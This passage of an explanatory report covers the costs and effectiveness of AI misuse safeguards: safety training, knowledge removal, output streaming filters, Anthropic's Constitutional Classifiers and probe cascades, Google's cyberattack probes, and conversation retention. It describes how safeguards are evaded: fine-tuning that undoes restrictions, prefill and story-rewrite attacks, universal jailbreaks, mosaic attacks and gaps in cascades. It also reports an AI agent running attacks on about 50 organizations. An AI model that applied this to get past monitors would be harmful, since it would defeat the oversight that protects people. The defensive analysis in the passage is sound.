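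Earlier training also affects what a model learns from safety training examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing the principles the models were supposed to follow. Two models then given identical safety training could still adopt different values, depending on the principles in those documents.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents designed training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, although the agents made many attempts. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. General ability stayed largely intact.

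However, Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Lindsey reports that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests already measure. When no test covers a harmful use, a developer has less to train against and no easy way to see whether the training worked. Most of this evidence also concerns the model's own misconduct, so it bears only indirectly on whether a model will refuse an intruder's request.

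### Removing knowledge after the model has learned it

A developer can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. In circuit breaking, one of the methods that O'Brien and colleagues tested, the developer adds small sets of extra weights at several layers. Training adjusts these weights so that dangerous text produces activations unrelated to the original ones, while harmless text produces nearly the same activations. Circuit breaking needs no new pretraining run, and it reduced biology scores about as much as data filtering did, with a similarly small effect on general ability.

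Circuit breaking also addressed a weakness of filtering, because models with it did badly on the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues got the best overall results by using both methods on the same model.

Knowledge is easier to remove if the developer decides in advance where the model will store it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellows program, introduced selective gradient masking for this purpose. A gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would help the model predict a given text better. Their method has four steps:

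1. Reserve a small part of the model for the dangerous subject.
2. When the model trains on a text labeled as dangerous, apply the gradient only to the reserved weights and discard the other changes.
3. For some of the texts labeled as harmless, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. Train normally on everything else.
4. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

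The method tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialize in the dangerous subject, training on unlabeled texts about it also changes mainly those weights. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After they removed the weights reserved for Spanish, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens.

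Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. It knew less biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and less than a second model trained without those articles or the ones on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It also kept more knowledge of those neighboring subjects than the second model.

This took about 5% more computing than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. The developer also pays for labeling the data, as with filtering, but serving requests costs no more. The 5% is only a rough guide for a commercial developer, because Shilov and colleagues measured knowledge by how well the models predicted text, and their models were thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones.

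The developer can get two models from one training run by keeping a copy from before the final step for trusted users, such as biosecurity researchers. Anthropic has since studied a related method that puts dual-use knowledge into modules that an operator can switch on or off.

### Fine-tuning that weakens the restriction

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, which may undo the restriction. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training their Wikipedia models on biology again until the models predicted biology text as well as an unrestricted model did.

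| Restriction | Biology text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| RMU, a method that removes knowledge after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Gradient masking withstood seven times as much training as RMU did, but no more than strict filtering did. O'Brien and colleagues' larger filtered models still resisted after training on 305 million tokens of weapons-related biology. An attack of that size took 34 GPU-hours (17 hours on two H200s), about 0.2% of the GPU time needed to train the model.

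O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to find good training material harder to get than computing power, since an attacker who can afford 34 GPU-hours can probably afford more. The set of papers and test questions they used cost its creators more than $200,000. The researchers suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, and more for truly dangerous material. Even so, none of their defenses, alone or together, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the relevant text in the prompt.

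Fine-tuning can also remove a restriction by accident. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge. Huang and colleagues found that the reasoning training that produced s1.1-32B had raised the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* warns that further training, or training a small model to imitate a larger one, may systematically weaken refusals. If the maker of the coding assistant fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own code, it should retest the refusals.

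An attacker may not need to retrain the model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found that models become less safe when users can write the first words of the answer themselves. A company that hosts the model can disable this feature, but a developer that has released the weights cannot.

### How the economics differ from those of external checks

A restriction trained into a model's weights is part of every copy of the model. Someone who downloads the model can run it without any input check, but removing the trained restriction takes effort. Weight-level controls are therefore the main technical protection a developer can give an open-weight model, though developers don't always provide much of it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped to develop attacks without objecting when British and American government institutes tested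 it.

O'Brien and colleagues used 2,900 GPU-hours for filtering, which is about 10 milliseconds of GPU time per request when spread over a billion requests. Llama Guard 3 used 74 milliseconds per request, so filtering would use less GPU time after about 140 million requests. The comparison is rough because the GPUs differ and a biology filter covers much less than a guard model. At a million requests a month, the coding assistant would take almost 12 years to receive that many.

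A restriction built into the weights applies to every customer. A company can set an input check's threshold separately for each group of users, but a single set of weights gives a hospital's researchers the same gaps in biology as everyone else. A developer can sell the same weights with two sets of external safeguards, but lifting those safeguards does not restore knowledge that training left out. If the coding assistant's model had no hacking skills, it would be as little use to the owner of the login page as to the intruder.

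Weight-level controls are also slow to change, though the delay depends on the method. Refusal training took Huang and colleagues a few minutes, but a developer has to retest the whole model before releasing it. Changing a pretraining filter requires a new training run, which took O'Brien and colleagues about five days on 128 GPUs for a model far smaller than today's leading ones. When a guard model works from a written policy, the operator only has to edit that policy. If the weights are already public, the developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall the old one.

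## Checking answers and actions as they are produced

When a harmful request gets past the input check and the model's training does not make it refuse, an output check can still stop the answer. The output check judges what the model wrote, so it does not have to predict what the model will write, but the user may have to wait for the check to finish. A company can hold the whole answer until the check finishes, check it in pieces as the model writes, or deliver it immediately and review it afterwards.

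### The delay from holding text back

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer takes ten seconds. If the application holds the whole answer for a check that takes 0.1 seconds, the user gets the last word only 0.1 seconds later than without the check, but the first word 10.1 seconds later.

Checking the answer in pieces shortens this wait. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the application holds back 100 tokens at a time, the first words appear after an extra two seconds, plus the time for the check. The added delay is B / r + v, where B is the number of tokens in a piece, r is the number the model writes per second, and v is the time for one check. The delay stays the same throughout the answer as long as each check finishes before the next piece is ready. Fifty tokens a second is about 37 words a second, much faster than people read, so most users would notice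 only the first wait.

| Timing | Added delay before the first words | Harmful text the user may see |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 10.1 s | None |
| Hold pieces of 100 tokens | 2.1 s | Pieces released before the harm was recognizable |
| Hold pieces of 25 tokens | 0.6 s | Pieces released before the harm was recognizable |
| Show text at once, with a check running up to 250 tokens behind | 0 | About 250 tokens |
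| Review afterwards | 0 | All 500 tokens |

The last column assumes that the check eventually detects the harm. A check on pieces can release some harmful text because the beginning of a harmful answer may look innocent. If an answer is harmful from the first word and the check needs 150 tokens to detect this, the user sees the first piece of 100 tokens but not the second.

Checking an answer in smaller pieces requires more checks. A 500-token answer needs 5 checks with 100-token pieces and 20 with 25-token pieces. If a guard model rereads the answer from the start at each check, it processes 1,500 tokens in the first case and 5,250 in the second. If it stores its earlier calculations, it processes only 500 in either case. Each check is also another chance to block a harmless answer, so a company should set the blocking threshold based on the share of whole answers that it blocks.

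Holding whole answers for checking, instead of 100-token pieces, would make users wait about 22 more hours in total over 10,000 requests. If 10 of those requests are harmful, this would at most hide the opening parts of 10 answers. That may be worthwhile for a chatbot used by children, because an abusive sentence does harm as soon as someone reads it. Half of a working attack program is often less useful to an intruder than the whole program, although the intruder can save whatever arrives before the block.

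### The choices that Microsoft and Amazon offer

Both cloud providers hold text back by default. *Content streaming*, Microsoft's guide to its service for OpenAI's models, describes a default mode that collects part of the answer, filters it, and then releases or blocks it. In the asynchronous mode, the user sees each token immediately while the filter runs in the background. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is roughly 250 tokens, or five seconds of output at 50 tokens a second.

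In Microsoft's example of a blocked answer, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude." The filter stops the answer with a warning that covers characters 65 to 1,056, so most of a song could already be on the screen. Microsoft advises customers who use this mode to have their applications remove such text from the screen. This protects a reader who did not want to see the text, but someone who was recording it still has it.

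AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar pair of modes for Amazon's cloud. The default mode scans one or more pieces before sending them. The asynchronous mode sends each piece immediately and blocks only those that come after the filter has found a problem. This mode also cannot mask sensitive information, such as a phone number, because masking has to happen before the user sees the text.

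Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for internal programming tools and writing assistants. In either mode, it charges for the tokens generated before a block, so an output check saves less money than an input check that stops a request before the model starts. In asynchronous mode, Microsoft's copyright protection for customers may not cover text that the filter flags late.

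Customers have a commercial reason to accept these risks. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for programmers, passes on users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter if text arrives slowly in big chunks. Microsoft (2023) originally reserved this mode for approved, trusted customers because it could display harmful text. Microsoft has since opened it to all customers.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

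Cloud filters of this kind look for broad categories such as hate and violence. Anthropic built a more specialized system to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had one check on the input and another on the answer as the model wrote it.

The name comes from the "constitution," a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic had its model Claude write many requests and answers of both kinds, then translated and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. It trained the two classifiers on these examples and on harmless requests from a contractor. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the constitution and generate new examples.

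Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 19 of every 20 attacks that would have got past the model's own training. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing than running it alone, and the share of refused conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is about 19 of the 5,000 conversations Anthropic checked, too few to rule out chance.

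Attacks that people could keep adjusting did better than the fixed set. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Over a week, 339 participants who passed at least the first question spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across the forbidden questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

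The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix the weakness.

### Judging the answer together with the request

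Separate input and output checks can miss problems because a request or an answer doesn't always make sense on its own. "Yes, the second one", for example, could answer many different questions. An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the request.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares an exchange classifier with Anthropic's earlier pair of checks. The exchange classifier first reads the request alone, as an input check does. It then reads the answer in batches of tokens while the model writes, considering each batch in the context of the whole conversation. It stores and reuses its earlier calculations instead of starting again with each batch.

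The earlier pair of classifiers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, to read requests and an even smaller model to read answers. The exchange classifier used Haiku 3.5 for both, which made it about 50% more expensive. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, so that neither could look safer just by refusing more.

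They then paid people to attack both systems with eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| | Earlier pair of checks | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.01871 | 0.00885 |
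| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |

The rate fell by half, but the evidence is weaker than 226,000 queries might suggest. At the earlier pair's rate, that many queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and the researchers found two. If the systems were equally strong and every query had the same chance of success, a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The 100-hour figure comes from a single attack. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much.

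Whether the improvement justifies the cost depends on the possible harm. Suppose the main model uses one cent of computing per answer, and the earlier pair adds 23.7% to that, as in Anthropic's first tests. The pair would cost about $2,370 per million requests, and the exchange classifier would cost about $1,200 more. A developer worried about weapons could easily justify the extra $1,200, but the maker of a small coding assistant might prevent more harm by spending it on other controls. Anthropic has since made exchange classification much cheaper by using it only on conversations that a simpler check flags as suspicious.

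### Actions that cannot be undone

A check on an irreversible action, such as an agent's login attempt, has to finish before the application carries out the action, because no later check can undo it.

Checking a command in pieces has no benefit, because the application can't run the command until the model has finished writing it. Each action is therefore delayed by the time one check takes. Suppose a task takes 40 actions, of which 5 are irreversible. The table uses the times measured for two guard models checking requests, and an assumed 30 seconds for a person to approve an action.

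| Check | Delay if all 40 actions wait | Delay if only the 5 irreversible actions wait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (74 ms) | 3 s | 0.4 s |
| WildGuard with a written verdict (418 ms) | 17 s | 2 s |
| A person (30 s) | 20 min | 2.5 min |

The automatic checks are fast enough to run before every action, but asking a person each time would make the assistant tiresome to use. False positives also add up over a task. If a check wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 33% of 40-action tasks. If it covers only the 5 irreversible actions in each task, it will interrupt about 5% of tasks. Running two checks on each action would help less than expected if both tend to miss the same harmful actions.

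The application can let reversible actions, such as editing a copy of a file, go ahead while a check is still running. But some tools, such as a command line, can both list files and erase them, so a developer who cannot reliably tell reversible commands from irreversible ones should make all of them wait. Alternatively, the agent can work on an isolated copy of the system, with a check before anything leaves the copy. This makes most of its actions reversible, and the user waits for one check at the end.

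The asynchronous modes are a poor fit for agents. A command that deletes a database may have fewer than 50 characters, so an application could receive the whole command before a filter running up to 1,000 characters behind has checked it. Microsoft's service reports how much of the text the filter has checked, so an application could show text immediately but delay a command until the filter has checked all of it. The command would also need a check on what it does, since a filter for hate or violence is not designed to flag the deletion of a database.

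### Reviewing conversations afterwards

Some attacks can't be detected from any single action or answer. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) reports an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. OpenAI gives a simpler example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), in which a user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Either question alone could come from someone who protects the company's network.

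A later review can examine these conversations together and stop further requests. If an intruder would send 200 harmful requests in a month and the provider suspends the account after 20, the review prevents 90% of them.

A provider can detect some patterns without the text of the conversations. Suppose a check catches 99% of harmful requests and an intruder makes 300 attempts from one account. If the misses are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one attempt gets through, but the provider will also see about 297 blocked requests from that account. These blocks appear in the classifier's results, which Anthropic keeps even for customers whose conversations it has agreed not to store. When no single request triggers a check, reviewers need the conversations themselves.

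When a false positive sends a conversation to review, the user still gets an answer, but a stranger may read the conversation, and the company may keep it for much longer. For consumer accounts, Anthropic retains flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven.

### Thirty days of stored conversations

Many business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic did not store their conversations. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30 days of storage for that model and for Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for approved partners. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* said that the requirement overrode these agreements and that businesses could not opt out. They could keep their old terms only by using older models.

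According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automatic system has flagged them. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

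Storing the text costs very little, since a million conversations of 600 tokens each take up about 2.4 gigabytes. The greater burdens are legal and organizational. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that businesses have to notify their own customers and update contracts when they add another holder of sensitive data. Banks, law firms and drug companies also work under rules about who may see certain information, so even a careful reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to read it. Keeping a month of conversations also creates a risk that someone will steal them.

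Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. Axios quotes a company report that calls it a real risk to the business, "especially if competitors do not follow," but essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. OpenAI did not follow, and in August 2026 it previewed a system that looks for patterns across conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning, without the text. The customer either stores the data or holds the encryption keys. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts Anthropic's main premise, that some serious risks may appear only across several interactions, but the companies disagreed about whether the developer had to hold the data.

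Anthropic then developed a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, and automatic systems search them for signs of serious misuse, stolen passwords, or agents that exceed their instructions. Pogorelec reports that a public beta began in November 2026 and that the alerts contain neither requests nor answers. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, conversations with the newest model, Fable 5.2, are still stored for 30 days by default, though eligible customers can temporarily use it with zero data retention.

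The new arrangement moves some of the cost to the customer. Anthropic charges nothing for the monitoring, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data, and its staff have to investigate the alerts. They have a strong incentive to investigate when an outsider has stolen a password or an agent has broken into an internal database, but an alert is less useful if the people who receive it are responsible for the misuse.

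## Using cheap checks to decide when to run expensive ones

Anthropic's exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with its request, ran on every conversation, although nearly all of them were harmless. A cascade avoids most of that expense by running a cheap check on every conversation and a more expensive one only on those the first check flags as suspicious. For a company that runs its own model, the cheapest first check is an activation probe, which uses numbers the model already computes.

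### How an activation probe works

At each of its processing steps, called layers, a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. Suppose a probe reads only three activations, 2, −1 and 3, with weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.2 and a constant of −1. The total is −0.4. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is the total, converts this to a probability of harm of about 0.40. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations, using weights learned from labeled examples.

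A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. Cunningham and colleagues describe a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model for which they count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. Reading every layer takes 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that could serve as an external classifier, needs about 21,000 times as many, or about 8 billion, because it uses each of its 4 billion weights in one multiplication and one addition.

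A probe that reads only one layer needs about 8,000 operations, a million times fewer than the small model. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a study of probes that detect malicious requests, reports a similar gap of about six orders of magnitude between probes and separate language models.

The saving depends on reading the activations of the model that is already answering. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also tested probes on conversations from smaller models by running the text through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, and reading its activations. By the same count, this takes about 64 billion operations per token, eight times as many as Gemma 3 4B needs. The maker of the coding assistant can't read the activations of its rented model, so it would have to pay to run a second model for the probes or use a cheap text classifier as its first check.

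### Scoring an unfinished answer

A probe can produce a new score after every token, which lets the system stop a harmful answer partway through. Training it to score each token is difficult because the labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe's score toward 50% throughout the shared paragraph.

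Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving the highest-scoring tokens the most weight in training. Training then doesn't penalize the probe for rating the opening as harmless, but penalizes it heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger a block. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score 0, the average is only 0.5. In use, the system keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

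The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get a model to help with weapons. When it read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. These false flags matter less when a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

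### The cost of a cascade

Suppose the cheap check costs c₁ per request, the expensive check costs c₂, and the cheap check escalates a share e of all requests. Over N requests, the cheap check runs N times and the expensive one runs e · N times. Dividing the total by N gives the average cost:

cost per request = c₁ + e · c₂

Anthropic's first cascade used two exchange classifiers and no probe. The smaller classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, the cascade uses an average of 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of this, which is the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

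By this formula, the cascade costs 2.3 times less than running the larger classifier on everything. The whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than the original exchange classifier, but a newer model and better engineering accounted for a threefold saving, leaving a factor of only 1.8 for the cascade. Some of the difference between 1.8 and 2.3 may come from rounding in the published figures.

A cascade saves money only if c₁ is less than (1 − e) · c₂. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, the cascade stops saving money once two-thirds of all requests are escalated. At a 10% escalation rate, eliminating escalation entirely would cut the cost only from 0.433 to 0.333 of c₂, so Anthropic had more to gain from a cheaper first stage than from escalating less.

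Replacing the small classifier with a probe makes c₁ almost zero. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the cost is about 0.055, which is 7.9 times lower than 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues measured a roughly eightfold reduction.

The same formula gives the average delay. If the second check takes 418 milliseconds, as WildGuard did when it wrote out its verdict, escalating 5.5% of requests adds an average of 23 milliseconds per request. This delay is spread unevenly, because about one request in 18 waits the full 418 milliseconds and the rest skip the second check.

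### Anthropic's production system

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues presented a system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining them worked better than using either alone, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

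Anthropic ran the system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, recording what the system would have done without letting it block anyone. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges.

| System | Computing, compared with the earlier pair of checks | Serious vulnerabilities per thousand test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
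|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of checks, rebuilt | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the earlier safety system's computing, not the main model's. If the earlier system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as in Anthropic's first tests, the new one adds about 0.8%. For answers that cost one cent each to generate, the cost of protection would fall from about $2,370 per million requests to about $83. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added cost at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

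Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to attack the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no attack that worked on all eight test questions.

Testers found only one vulnerability in the cascade with the probe, but that is too little evidence to show that the probe made it safer. The cascade of two classifiers had five in 569,000 queries. If both cascades were equally vulnerable, the smaller test of the one with the probe would have found one or none about half the time. If the cascade with the probe were as vulnerable as the earlier pair of checks, the chance of a result this good would be about 15%. These calculations assume that every query was equally likely to succeed, but the testers, questions and protected models changed between tests. Testers of the two cascades also received sample questions and the grading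 criteria, which should have improved their attacks.

The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for either the cascade of two classifiers or the production system. Experts outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the production system may also have one that the testers missed.

### Two figures for the earlier system's refusals

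Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the original paper on Constitutional Classifiers. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier pair of checks for their own comparison, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. This second comparison is fairer because the same researchers built and measured both systems, though on different models and over different periods.

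The cascade of two classifiers refused even fewer requests, at 0.036%. Adding the probe saved computing but caused about 140 more refusals per million requests. In the one-cent example, it saves about $576 per million requests, or roughly $4 for each extra refusal. If the two systems stop the same attacks, the probe is worth using as long as a wrongly blocked request costs the company less than $4. Some of the refused requests were probably harmful, so the probe is slightly more worthwhile than this estimate suggests.

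### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models. They trained the probes on only 3,175 examples, nearly all short. They then tested them on harmful requests hidden in large codebases, and the harmless inputs in that test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens fails when a harmful request of 90 tokens is buried in an input of about 900,000, because the request is only one ten-thousandth of the text. An attention probe, which learns to give important tokens more weight, failed almost as often. Using only the highest-scoring tokens finds the harmful request, but a few tokens in a million harmless ones are likely to score high by chance. As a compromise, Google selected a probe that averages the scores within windows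 of ten tokens, again giving important tokens more weight, and uses the highest average.

| Check | Harmful long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging all tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0% | 43% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 1% | 1.2% | 36% |
| One probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 0% | 82% | 39% |
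| Selected probe | 3% | 1.2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6% | 0.7% | 21% |

Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. A probe costs almost nothing per request, so most of its expense comes from training and testing. A developer would have to repeat at least part of that work for each new model because its activations differ.

The new designs did not fix the weakness shown in the last column. Another Gemini model rewrote each attack as part of a story, and the researchers counted a success only if the attack got past the check and the answer was as harmful as one from a model without safety training. The selected probe missed 42% of these attacks, twice as many as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defense.

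This result is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's view that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its answers. However, Google's probe reads one layer and covers only the request, while Anthropic's reads every layer and also covers the answer.

Google's cascade allows a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above an upper one, and sends everything in between to Flash. To set the thresholds, the researchers start with Flash classifying every request. They then shift requests to the probe from both ends of the score range, at each step choosing the end that adds fewer errors per Flash call avoided. They prefer fixed thresholds to random decisions in borderline cases because an attacker could resubmit a request until a random decision allowed it.

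With this arrangement, the cascade had a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error measure gives the most weight to false positives on ordinary requests. The probe is nearly free, so Flash handled about 2% of the test material. The setting with the lowest error sent 8% of requests to Flash according to the main text, or about 3% according to an appendix. Sending more requests to Flash made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong.

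The error bars are wide and most of them overlap, so the evidence that the cascade was more accurate than Flash is weaker than the evidence that it was about as accurate with far less computing. The findings have informed Google's use of probes in Gemini products.

### Filtering by topic

The first stage of a cascade can filter conversations by subject instead of by signs of harm. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers tuned to catch nearly every conversation about biology or self-harm. A reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then checks the selected conversations against a detailed policy.

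OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. That adds up to about 19% on top of all other computing, close to the 23.7% that Anthropic's first classifiers added. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's Safety Reasoner covers more than text about weapons. It also checks images and Sora 2 videos step by step as the models generate them. OpenAI often uses a lot of computing for these checks when it launches a model, starting with stricter policies and adjusting them as it learns more about the risks.

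Even an expensive reasoning check makes many mistakes. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model judges each text under several policies at once and is marked right only if every judgment is correct. Safety Reasoner got 52.2% of the texts right, compared with 46.3% and 43.6% for OpenAI's two publicly released gpt-oss-safeguard models. With ten policies, a model that was right 94% of the time on each would get only about 54% of the texts right, if its mistakes were independent.

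Anthropic also applies its cascade to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 (June 2026) describes a probe that escalates traffic it flags as suspicious. The *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes a probe that escalates any traffic it flags as related to cybersecurity, which suggests a broader filter. In both systems, a separate classifier then helps decide whether to block a request, and a weaker Claude model answers blocked requests on most interfaces.

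A topic filter is harder to evade, because an attacker has to disguise the subject as well as the intention. The expensive check then has to separate attackers from defenders. Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours and obtained no complete working attack with that model alone. It reported 11 possible breaks, but 10 were mosaic attacks made up of defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows, so escalating those requests to the expensive check would not have helped.

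How much a topic filter saves depends on the product's customers. If 2% of a general chatbot's conversations concern cybersecurity, a filter for that topic sends about 2% of all conversations to the expensive check. In a product for security professionals, it might send nearly all of them and save almost nothing.

The timing of a block matters as well as its accuracy. On ExploitBench, a test in which the model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts by Fable 5. The flag came after 27 turns on average, even though the test was not specially designed to hide its activity, as a determined intruder would.

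### What the cheap check never passes on

A cascade uses two checks, but it does not give two chances to catch every attack. If the first stage fails to escalate an attack, the second stage never sees it. When only the second stage can block, the cascade misses

m₁ + (1 − m₁) · m₂

of all attacks, where m₁ is the share that the first stage fails to escalate and m₂ is the share of escalated attacks that the second stage lets through. This can't be lower than the miss rate of the second stage running on everything, if that stage judges each case in the same way.

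The table compares several arrangements. Unless noted otherwise, each check misses 5% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests, and the checks' mistakes are independent.

| Arrangement | Missed out of 10,000 attacks | Blocked out of 100,000 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive check on everything | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cascade | 975 | 10 |
| Cascade whose first stage misses 1% and escalates 5.5% of harmless requests | 595 | 55 |
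| Both checks on everything, either can block | 25 | 1,990 |

The cascade blocks a request only if both checks flag it, so it blocks few harmless requests but misses more attacks than the expensive check alone. Running both checks on every request and blocking if either flags it catches more attacks, but it also blocks more harmless requests and saves no computing. The number of missed attacks differs less between the two arrangements if the checks tend to miss the same ones. If both checks missed the same 5% of 10,000 attacks, each arrangement would miss 500.

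The systems at Google and Anthropic give the probe more influence over the outcome than the simple cascade does. Google's probe can block a request by itself when its score is very high, so it can catch attacks that Flash would have allowed. In Anthropic's system, the probe's score counts toward the final decision and can decide a borderline case. Neither feature helps when the probe gives an attack a low score. Guard-Chain, the three-stage input check, had the same problem with unfamiliar attacks.

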